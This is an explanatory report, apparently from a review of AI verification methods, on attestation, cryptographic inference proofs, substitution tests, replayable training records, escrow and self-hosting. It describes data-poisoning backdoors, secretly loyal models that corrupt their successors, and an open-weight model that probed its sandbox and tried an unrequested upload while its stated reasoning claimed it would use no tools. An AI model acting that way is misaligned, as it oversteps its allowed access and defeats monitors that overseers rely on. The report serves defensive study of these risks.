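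Most of this penalty came from the hardware available for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as normal inference, but they noted in 2025 that this protection did not extend across several GPUs. An audit runs once per version, so a high cost per token may be acceptable, but a developer would find it much harder to accept for every user's conversation.

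These three tests measured ordinary performance and could not have found a well-hidden trigger. But the auditor chooses the code that runs inside, and could in principle run a trigger scanner or a set of probes. The auditor would then get the results of white-box tests without holding the weights. The developer would want to read the code first to make sure it could not leak the weights through its results, and an auditor who keeps its methods secret might refuse to show it.

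### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a similar idea in a consumer product, Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for a phone. In Apple's design, the phone sends a request only to a server that attests to running software listed in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. Schnabl and colleagues cite it as a precedent for letting anyone rebuild and examine the environment.

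Private Cloud Compute protects well against a rogue administrator or an intruder who changes the software on one server, but less well against Apple itself. In the 2024 design, Apple made the server chips, wrote the software, ran the service and supplied the phone that performed the check, so a user who suspected the whole company would be using an Apple device to check Apple's signature. Outside inspection of the published software helps, because a back door there would be visible, but it does not cover the chips or the signing keys.

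Amazon has a smaller conflict of this kind in the *Attestable Audits* prototype, because it both hosts the machine and vouches for the hardware. An outside authority would do better to choose a chip maker, a host and a developer with no common owner.

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a particular model produced an answer, and the proof does not rely on a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each answer, the developer writes the model's calculation as a large set of equations and proves that they all hold. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the person checking it learns nothing about the weights except that the equations hold.

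Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain sumcheck, a common technique. A language model's computation is mostly matrix multiplication, and each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random challenge, and the prover must answer with a simple polynomial consistent with its earlier answers. A false claim about a sum of about a billion terms would have to survive about 30 unpredictable challenges, which is overwhelmingly unlikely.

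The time needed to produce a proof has fallen fast. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that a reply of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days to prove. A year later, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Part of the improvement comes from proving a whole sequence at once, whereas the old estimate assumed a separate proof for every token.

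| System | Model size (weights) | Proving time per token | What the proof covers | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds | Every token of the reply | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which 16 billion work on each token | 0.009 seconds | By default, the one token that follows 1,024 others | 19 MB | Yes |

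The three systems ran on different GPUs, so their times can be compared only roughly. Anthropic built FlashProve, one of the few verification tools here that a leading developer has made for its own kind of product. Its default check is narrow, but an optional check covers every token of a stored reply by a looser standard.

Proving an answer still takes far longer than producing it. Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the original calculation. A service could instead prove a random 1 per cent of its answers, which would add about 41 to 50 per cent to its computing time. By the rule of three, 300 random proofs would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing someone who had tampered with one answer in 100. The developer would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones it had to prove.

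There is also some loss of accuracy. Computers usually run language models with rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and the number of requests handled together. Solberg's system proves the computations of a version that uses exact whole-number arithmetic, and the service has to run that version. On a standard text, the whole-number version's top-ranked next token matched the original model's at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two common tests of knowledge and mathematics, the two versions' scores differed by under two percentage points for both models tested.

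Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a closed model. This does not matter if the weights are public, but a company that keeps them secret would need a zero-knowledge system.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to avoid changing the model. The system records the calculation the service actually performs and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding. The developer's commitment covers the hidden system prompt as well as the weights. In the council's case, the supplier could keep its prompt secret but could not change it in September without publishing a new commitment.

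In exchange, the guarantee is looser. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model. It is reasonable for that purpose but does not protect against someone who wants to insert one sentence. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the computation needed for the proof by about 6.6, and one sentence in a long reply could still fall below the threshold.

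Unlike attestation, a proof does not rely on the chip maker, but it covers only the calculation, so it cannot show that the developer kept no copy of the question. Attestation can support that claim if the measured software stores nothing and the hardware keeps the operator out.

### Tests from outside

Customers without attestation or proofs can still look for signs that a provider has switched models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this switch model substitution and notes that a dishonest provider can hide it by mixing answers from the real and substitute models, or by recognising test questions and answering those with the real model.

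*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the returned text and a copy of the claimed model. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for that overall shift. It then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising and flags the provider if there are too many.

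An audit using 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took between two and eight minutes of GPU time. The highest false-alarm rate among 26 honest services was 6.9 per cent. When a provider sent 10 per cent of requests to a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

In one of the remaining settings, the substitute was an older release of the same model, served by the model's own developer. The test never detected it at 10 per cent, even with 400 requests, and detected it 7 per cent of the time at 25 per cent. When another provider served the same older model, the test detected it 69 per cent of the time at 10 per cent. The error rate therefore depends heavily on which substitute the provider chooses and how the provider runs it.

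This check is cheap and useful against commercial fraud, but it is less suited to detecting a back door. A back-doored copy of the claimed model can write almost exactly the same text until its trigger appears, as Lamerton and Roger's loyal models did in ordinary conversations, so the test would find few differences to count.

An authority that holds the weights can run a stronger check by putting some past requests through the audited model and comparing the results with the original answers. Song notes that methods of this kind work well when the checker has the weights, the full input and the random seed used to generate the output. An ordinary customer of a closed model has none of these. A regulator might obtain all three, though it would still depend on the developer for honest records of the requests.

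*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method between repeating the calculation and fully proving it. The provider commits to the numbers inside the model during a calculation and reveals a small selection on demand. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. The method is faster because it gives up a cryptographic guarantee and assumes that different models produce distinguishable internal numbers. That assumption is more plausible for two unrelated models than for an audited model and a lightly altered copy.

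### What attestation still asks people to trust

Attestation is the most practical of these methods for a large model in daily use because it does not require a separate proof for every answer, but it also relies on the most assumptions.

The first is the chip maker. Anyone who obtains its signing keys can produce a validly signed statement about a machine that is running something else or doesn't exist. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can decide whose signature to trust. This makes a result harder to fake but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking into one environment is enough to expose the weights.

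Security also depends on who has physical access to the machine. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted execution environments. Some environments leak information through side effects of their calculations, and others fail when an attacker interferes with the processor or memory. Makers can fix some of these flaws with new firmware, and a careful user rejects statements from machines that lack the fixes. But a developer that hosts its own model has as long as it likes to tamper with the machine. An authority worried about the developer should therefore prefer a site that someone else runs and that inspectors can visit.

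The measurement also has to be complete, as the council's chatbot showed, because a signed statement covers only what the designer chose to measure. Before relying on it, an auditor should list everything that can change the model's answers or send the user's data elsewhere, and check each item against the statement.

Almost nobody compares hashes by hand, so users must also trust the app that does it for them. If the developer wrote that app, it could display a tick without checking anything. The comparison should run in software written by someone else, or at least in an app whose build outsiders can reproduce.

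### A valid signature on a bad model

Even if every assumption holds, attestation establishes only which software and weights are running. A chip will sign the hash of a back-doored model as it would any other, and the harmful release of Amazon's coding assistant would have passed an identity check. Cryptographic proofs have the same limit, since they can show that a model computed its answer correctly even if the model has a back door.

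If an auditor later finds a back door in one version, they can use the signed record to identify which answers came from that version and who may need to be warned. The record can also serve as evidence in court. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to prove which model was driving at the time of an accident.

Each new version also needs its own examination. This problem was behind the courts' dispute over future versions of Claude, and the British inspectors faced it with five versions of one base station. An AI service may change its prompt or serving code far more often than its weights, so an auditor would soon fall behind if every change required a full audit. A more realistic rule would require a full audit for new weights and a quicker review for changes to the prompt or code, which people can read.

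The user's software can enforce such a rule by refusing to connect to any version missing from the audit log. The developer could then no longer change the measured parts of the system unnoticed, but urgent security fixes would also have to wait for the auditor.

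## Can outsiders check how a model was trained?

Even if an auditor can confirm that a live machine is running the weights they examined, they still have to find out where those weights came from. The weights don't include a list of the documents used to train them. A developer could train a model on secret data and then write a false training history that ends in exactly the same weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that the developer could do this simply by declaring that training began from the finished weights. To establish the true history, an auditor needs records made during training and some way to check them.

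### Ken Thompson's compiler

A program can contain a back door even if its source code does not. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic explanation in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described changing a compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, the resulting program would also accept a password he knew.

Anyone reading the compiler's source code would soon have noticed this, so Thompson added another change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and reinsert both changes whenever somebody compiled a new version of it. He could then delete both changes from the source code, and every new version compiled with the old compiler would still have the back door.

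AI developers face a similar problem when they use existing models to help build new ones. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a secretly loyal model that tampers with the development of its successors to give them the same loyalty. This would require AI that can do most AI research itself. An auditor who read only the code and data that people wrote might miss the tampering.

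Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a partial answer to Thompson's problem that uses a second compiler the checker trusts. In the simplest case, the checker uses the trusted compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies, though its machine code will usually differ from the suspect compiler's because the two compilers translate differently. The checker then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always produces the same output from the same source code, the final result should match the suspect compiler's machine code bit for bit.

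Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. As with a reproducible build, a match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source. The method doesn't carry over easily to AI, because training a model with different software normally produces different weights, and no second step makes them match.

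### XZ Utils and the gap before release

Tampering can also happen after the stage that reviewers inspect. In February 2024 somebody using the name Jia Tan added a back door to XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. The back door let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, a standard tool for logging in remotely. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that part of it was "solely in the distributed tarballs", the packages of source files released to Linux distributors. Anyone who read only the project's public repository would have missed the altered script that put the back door into the finished program.

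Whoever was behind the name Jia Tan spent over two years working towards a position of trust, while other accounts, probably fake, pressured the original maintainer. Jia Tan eventually gained access by receiving a maintainer's permissions, not by breaking in.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the back door by chance in late March while investigating why SSH logins were using so much processor time. It might have gone undetected much longer if it had used less. When he found it, the affected versions had mostly reached only development editions of Linux.

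Comparing the released packages with the repository would have exposed the altered script. At an AI developer, the files that the training machines read can similarly differ from the data and code that reviewers approved, so a useful training record has to cover the files on the machines.

### A record that an auditor can replay

A proof of training data, as Choi and colleagues define it, is a procedure by which a developer convinces an auditor which data produced a model. It builds on earlier work on "proof of learning", in which a checker repeats parts of a training run. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

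1. Before training, the developer hashes the data, code and settings and gives the hashes to the auditor.
2. The developer uses the data's hash to generate the random starting weights and the order in which the model will see the data.
3. During training, the developer logs every stage. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry would alter every later hash.
4. At regular intervals, the developer saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the state of training. This includes the weights, the position in the data and the other numbers needed to resume.
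5. When training ends, the developer gives the auditor the last hash, which seals the log.
6. The auditor then picks segments at random, loads the checkpoint before each one, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The auditor has to choose the segments after the log is sealed, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could falsify only the segments that would go unchecked. The second step prevents the more elaborate fraud of designing or reordering data so that training appears to produce weights the developer already has. Changing a single character of the data would completely change the order.

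An intact chain of hashes shows that nobody edited the record later, but not that the claimed training produced the record, because a developer can hash a false entry as easily as a true one. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes this distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

The record also has to cover the base model's training. If it covers only fine-tuning, every replay could match even if someone had planted a back door in the base model.

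### Why honest replays can disagree

Repeating a segment of training on a different machine rarely gives exactly the same weights, even if everyone is honest. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Different chips split up long sums in different ways, and training a model involves an enormous number of these sums.

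Choi and colleagues therefore allow some difference between the replayed weights and the recorded ones. They divide the distance between the two by roughly how far the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the ratio is small enough. The limit must be loose enough that the auditor doesn't accuse honest developers, but if it is too loose, a dishonest developer can hide a change within it. The researchers acknowledge that small changes to the weights could be enough to insert a back door.

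Exact replay removes this margin. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fixed the order of operations during fine-tuning, then replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, using matching hardware and software. Every step matched to the last bit. For the models with 7 billion weights, the whole system made training 13 to 50 per cent slower, depending on the length of the text passages. Fixing the order of operations caused nearly all of the slowdown, and hashing and logging added less than 1 per cent.

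In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights from scratch and released its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a training step on an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same result. Training this way cost about five times as much as with optimised software.

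This is probably the closest thing in AI to Wheeler's second compiler, since a tampered chip would give a different answer from the others. But the answers match exactly only if every machine uses Gensyn's own library of arithmetic operations, so Thompson's warning still applies to that library.

### The odds of picking the altered segment

Repeating an entire training run would cost about as much as the original, so auditors replay a sample. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and secretly alters one. An auditor who replays 50 segments at random has a 5 per cent chance of picking the altered one. To reach 95 per cent, the auditor would have to replay 950.

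The chance of catching the developer rises quickly with the number of segments altered. If a of N segments are altered, an auditor who replays s of the N finds at least one altered segment with probability 1 − C(N − a, s)/C(N, s), where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments from N. Fifty replays have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten altered segments, and a chance above 99 per cent if 100 were altered. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch widespread cheating but will usually miss a single change.

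Even a small sample can be slow to check, because the auditor has to start each replay from an earlier checkpoint. In one of Xia and colleagues' tests, the auditor sampled ten of 100 fine-tuning steps and found that the eighth one it checked was falsified. By then it had replayed 34 steps, which took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself.

### How little poison a back door needs

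A single altered segment may be enough to plant a back door. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

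For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. If the training run were divided into 1,000 equal segments, all 250 documents could fit into one segment, where they would make up 0.16 per cent of the text. Replaying 50 segments chosen at random would then give only a 5 per cent chance of including that one.

Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random, however, which would be a poor way to evade an audit. The documents would fall in about 220 of the 1,000 segments, and 50 replays would almost certainly include at least one of these. An exact replay would expose the undeclared text. A replay that allows for small differences might not, because one document among 260 million tokens could change the result less than ordinary rounding does.

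A careful developer would therefore put the poison in as few segments as possible. Some evidence suggests that this makes the attack harder. When the researchers resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total if each batch contained more of them, and further clean training gradually weakened the back door. But a developer could use more than 250 documents and add them near the end of training. It could also insert the back door during fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

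These simple back doors made a model produce gibberish, switch languages or comply with harmful requests. A broad secret loyalty might need far more data, but an audit designed to catch only large additions to the training data would still miss simple back doors.

### Ways to improve the odds

An auditor can test every segment before choosing which to replay. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly memorise their most recent training data, so a checkpoint should predict that data unusually well. Checking this on 1 per cent of the data takes only about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. The test exposes invented checkpoints and data that the developer claimed to use but left out, but not secret additions, because the auditor doesn't have the added text. A large addition may cause a suspicious jump in the weights, but the researchers concede that a modest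 one in a few segments would go undetected.

Xia and colleagues choose which training steps to check partly by looking for anomalies in the developer's own log. They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using an audit designed to have a 90 per cent chance of picking an altered step. When the cheating changed the size of the updates, the method cut the audit's time by 49 or 67 per cent. When the cheating skipped updates, the log contained no useful clues and the audit took 38 per cent longer. A dishonest developer could also smooth out the anomalies before sealing the log.

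*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, which makes it hard to slip in an unlogged update between two logged ones. The system also replays about 1 per cent of updates during training. In tests that spread undeclared text evenly through a run, it almost always detected the amounts known to be enough for poisoning. But if a developer falsified a single update, a 1 per cent sample would have only a 1 per cent chance of including it.

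The fast version of this system also relies on a disguised program running on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge it. That assumption is fair for the public research leaderboard they built, but less so for a large company with strong reasons to attack the program. Their design allows a cryptographic proof to replace the program, though the system would be slower.

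| Scheme | Largest model tested (weights) | Main extra cost | Main weakness against a developer's back door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3% of training compute, before any replays | Misses small additions of data |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Trusts a program on the developer's machines |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion, fine-tuning only | 13–50% more training time at 7 billion weights | Does not check how the base model was trained |
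| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About five times the training cost | Needs many auditors to cover the whole run |

If a developer could give a cryptographic proof of every training update, outsiders would not have to rely on checking a sample. *zkDL* (2023) could prove an update in under a second, but the network had only 10 million weights. According to the review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a developer can now combine the proofs of separate updates into one certificate for the whole training run. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it can leave most of the model unchanged.

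*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the work of checking the training history. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test text, and the developer proves how well the model performs on it. The work doesn't grow with the length of training, but the method could miss a back door's trigger as easily as any other test of behaviour.

### An accurate record of bad training

All of these records can show only that the developer trained the model as declared. If the developer disguises the 250 poisoned documents as ordinary web pages and includes them in the declared data, every hash and replay will still match. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this attack from what their system can detect. The auditor would have to search the data for the poison, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

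The record still makes a dishonest developer more likely to be caught, because the developer cannot quietly edit the evidence in it. If somebody discovers the trigger two years later, an auditor can look up which documents contained it. An honest developer could use the same record to trace the source if an outsider had planted the trigger.

Reinforcement learning is harder to record in this way. The model produces much of the data during training, so the developer cannot commit to it beforehand. Choi and colleagues state that their method does not apply in this case. A developer can log the data as the model produces it, but the data needs close scrutiny. Forethought warns that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to design innocent-looking examples that push it towards a hidden goal.

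Replay also requires the developer to share its most valuable secrets, its data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) predicted that developers would refuse to reveal them. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The auditor would still need hardware that can train part of the model, and few organisations have enough for the largest models.

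### Who can overrule the controls?

Companies can also use internal controls to make secret changes harder. Access controls limit who can alter the data, code and weights. Two-person approval prevents anyone from making a change alone, and companies can use insider-threat programmes to identify employees who may be acting against them. Banerjee and Aarne consider such defences significantly underdeveloped. In January 2026, Forethought's author suspected that leading AI companies neither tracked all their training data in a tamper-proof way nor reliably prevented someone from swapping a widely used model for another.

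With good controls, a rogue engineer who wanted to add 250 documents to the training data would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, and would leave a log entry that neither of them could delete. But the approvals have to come from independent people, as the apparently fake accounts around XZ Utils showed, and they have to be impossible to skip. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but the company said an employee circumvented it to change Grok's instructions.

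The same controls are much weaker against the company's leadership. A chief executive could appoint both approvers, describe the poisoned data as part of a confidential project, or order a training run on machines that the log doesn't cover. Employees might refuse or report it, and each person who has to cooperate makes the secret harder to keep. But the engineers who load a disguised dataset may not know what is in it.

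An outside authority could make these controls harder to overrule by taking part in them. If a regulator received the log's latest hash every day, the developer's leadership could not rewrite the records later. It would have to falsify them during training, before knowing which segments the regulator would replay. The regulator could also require the logged run to produce the same weights that customers are using. A model trained outside the log would not meet this requirement, and the regulator could refuse to approve it.

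## What do escrow and self-hosting protect against?

Checking a model's training, its weights or the machine that runs it requires some cooperation from the developer. A customer can reduce that dependence by having a copy of the system outside the developer's control. With escrow, a third party stores the copy and gives it to the customer in agreed circumstances. With self-hosting, the customer runs its own copy from the start. Both protect fairly well against losing the system, but neither removes anything hidden in it.

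### How software escrow works

Businesses have used software escrow for decades, mainly to guard against a supplier going bankrupt. Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software from a small firm. The hospital can run the program but can't easily repair it without the source code, which the firm wants to keep secret. The firm (the depositor) therefore gives the source code to an escrow agent, who may release it only to the hospital (the beneficiary) and only under conditions that all three have agreed to.

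A useful deposit also contains the build instructions, a list of the outside tools that the build needs, and any passwords or keys. The firm should update it with every release. The cheapest check is to confirm that the files open and match the list, but a deposit can pass and still be useless because one tool is missing. For more money, the agent's engineers can build the program on a clean machine and compare it with the version the hospital runs. Britain's Huawei inspectors struggled to match source code to installed software, even with vetted staff and years to work.

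The contract lists the events that allow release, typically bankruptcy or a failure to maintain the software. The hospital tells the agent that one of these has happened, and the firm usually gets a fixed period to object. If the firm objects, an arbitrator or court decides whether the agent must release the code. Once the code is released, the hospital can use it to maintain its own system but not to sell a competing product. Government key escrow is a different arrangement that gives a state access to the keys for encrypted messages.

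### What a model deposit would need

| Step | Conventional software | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Source code, build instructions and tools | Weights, serving code, system prompt and settings |
| Verification | Build the program and compare it with the installed version | Check the hashes, run the model and compare its answers with the live service |
| Use after release | Programmers repair and extend the code | Engineers run the model, and need further training to change it |
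| Result of a theft | The thief can read the code and build the program | The thief can run the model at once, given the hardware |

Weights are a poor substitute for source code. A programmer can read source code, correct a line and rebuild the program, whereas a customer who receives weights can run or fine-tune the model but can't see how the developer made it. The closest equivalent to source code would be the training data, training code and checkpoints. Even with all of those, rebuilding the model would cost about as much as the original training.

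The customer also needs suitable hardware. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 180 billion stored weights, according to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026). At two bytes each, the weights take up 360 gigabytes. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes running compressed versions of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer made by NVIDIA. So a customer may need much less hardware, but an auditor would have to examine the compressed file separately. It's better to work out these requirements in a rehearsal than after the developer has gone bankrupt.

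The hash of the deposit should match the hashes in the auditor's certificate and in the signed statement from the live machine. Otherwise a dishonest developer could deposit a clean model and run a different one. If the developer encrypts the weights before depositing them, the escrow agent can hash only the encrypted file, which might contain anything. Someone has to decrypt the file at least once to check it, perhaps inside a trusted execution environment that keeps the weights from the agent's staff.

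The developer's strongest objection to escrow is probably the risk of theft, since every deposit is another copy of its most valuable asset. One precaution is to encrypt the weights and split the key among the developer, the agent and the customer so that any two of them can open the file. A thief at the agent's office would then get nothing usable, and the developer couldn't block a release by withholding its part. But the developer would have to trust the agent and customer not to open the file early.

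There are few, if any, public examples of escrow for a leading model's weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is useful to researchers, but Anthropic keeps the copies itself and no customer can demand one. The promise also covers only the company's lifetime, and a customer would most need an escrow agent after the company is gone.

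### What a deposited copy can settle

Escrow works best when service is lost slowly, as in a bankruptcy or the retirement of an old model. It helps much less in a sudden shutdown, because releasing the escrowed material can take weeks if the developer objects. A customer who can't tolerate an interruption needs a copy already running where the developer can't reach it, as the Pentagon had with Claude.

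A deposit can also help settle disputes about what a model did. Suppose a woman complains that a council's chatbot told her in March that she had no right of appeal, and the supplier replies that its model would never have said that. An investigator could take the March version out of escrow and give it the stored conversation. If it produces the same wrong answer, the supplier's denial is hard to defend.

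A different answer from the deposited model would be harder to interpret. The live service might have used other weights or another system prompt, or the model might have picked its words at random. To narrow down the cause, the deposit has to include the system prompt and settings, and the service has to log the random seed and the model's full input. A signed record from the live machine would still be the best evidence of which version gave the original answer.

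The third use is later investigation. If an escrow agent had held the original Grok 4, for example, investigators could have repeated users' questions with different prompts and examined the weights, even after xAI changed the live system. They would still have needed the training data and internal records to establish intent, so an agreement meant to support investigations should cover those too. An agent could also keep a model long enough for auditors to examine it with scanners that don't exist yet.

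However, any trigger in the weights goes into escrow with them, and the escrow agent's tests are no more likely to activate it than anyone else's. The customer also depends on the developer for new versions. After a release from escrow, the customer's programmers can fix the serving code, but a better model has to come from somebody with the data and computing power to train one.

### Self-hosting and the Qwen incident

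*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which the Canadian AI company Cohere posted on 26 October 2026, describes a common argument for self-hosting, that a company's data can't leave the building if it runs the weights on its own servers. Many of the models that companies self-host are Chinese. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the year before March 2026.

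A self-hosted model that only receives and returns text can't send data out, because its weights are a file of numbers and can't open a network connection. But many companies now use models as agents, where the surrounding software carries out commands the model writes. If those commands can reach the internet, a self-hosted model can send data out.

Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to do this. Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule that detects a certain kind of malicious download. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud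 storage address in Beijing.

Nothing left Cohere's test environment, because it had no route to the internet, and the string contained no user data. But the model's visible reasoning just before the attempt ended with the conclusion that it would not use any tools, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the attempt.

Cohere found the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and running the same task again produced a correct rule. At a rate of one in 100,000, a customer would need about 300,000 test calls for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Cohere pointed out that there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling ten million calls a week.

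### Deliberate channel or leftover from training?

Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the attempt was deliberate or a leftover from training. The second explanation is plausible, since Alibaba may have trained the model on practice machines that used Alibaba's storage, and the model may occasionally repeat a command it learned there.

Cohere looked for a cause by giving the model the beginning of its own command and having it write the rest, hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 per cent of the completions, the model tried to contact an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys, which Cohere interpreted as an attempt to obtain credentials. When the researchers added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent. The share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent, and the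 most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

These percentages don't measure how often the model would start a network command, because a model given half of one will tend to finish it. The jump from 4 to 92 per cent also suggests that the results depend heavily on how the researchers worded the beginning. The original upload attempt is better evidence of whether the model would start a command itself, since Cohere says it happened without such help, but Cohere published only one record of it.

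*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists other objections. The addresses generated in Cohere's reproduction included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders. Nobody had run Llama, DeepSeek or another open model in the same environment for comparison. The news site VentureBeat looked up the Beijing storage address and found nothing there, though the address might have existed at the time of the test.

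Three days after Cohere's post, the security company Check Point published its own replay in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The company cut off the recorded command just before the destination and let the model complete it 64 times. The completions contained 52 different hosts, some of them invalid, according to the security newsletter issue *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026). If someone had trained the model to contact one particular server in this situation, that server should have appeared much more often.

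Like Cohere's follow-up tests, the replay is limited because it starts after the model has decided to use a tool. Wes notes that it can't show how often a fresh task would lead to an upload. Le Recul reports that in a separate inquiry, the evaluation company Vals AI found related behaviour in a smaller Qwen model but no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data.

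Cohere has a commercial interest in the story, which is a good reason to distrust its framing. It sells its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with free models such as Qwen, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) points out. Cohere also used its post to urge governments to set requirements for where models come from. But it released the raw record and a script for reproducing its follow-up tests, and it didn't claim to have proved intent. Alibaba had not answered questions from The Register or VentureBeat by the time they published their reports.

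An accident looks considerably more likely than a back door. The upload destinations varied, the one in the original attempt may never have existed, and the model had also invented an earlier conversation, which suggests confusion. Le Recul reports that Cohere saw such inventions in about 1 per cent of Qwen3.8's first replies but couldn't link them to the upload. A fair test would give several models the same fresh tasks hundreds of thousands of times and count unrequested uploads. If only Qwen models favoured Alibaba's servers, the next step would be to examine Alibaba's training environments, which the public weights don't include.

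An accident could still become a real leak. Le Recul points out that somebody else could claim an unused storage address. If a model sometimes sends files to such an address, whoever claims it could receive them without any help from the developer.

### What isolation stops

A customer can block the upload without knowing whether it was intentional. Cornelißen advises denying agents all outgoing connections by default and allowing only the destinations a task needs. He also recommends blocking the address that supplies cloud access keys and logging every attempted command, including blocked ones. Cohere noticed the Beijing attempt only because it could see what its test environment had blocked.

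These controls work on any developer's model and don't require anyone to understand its weights. But an agent that can't reach the internet can't look up documentation, install packages or send email, and each exception restores a possible channel to the outside. For example, an agent allowed to upload to one approved code repository could put confidential text there.

Even a completely isolated model can affect outside systems through its answers. Suppose a bank runs a coding assistant on a machine with no network connection, and its programmers copy the code it writes to the bank's public website. If the assistant has put a security flaw in that code, an attacker can exploit it from outside.

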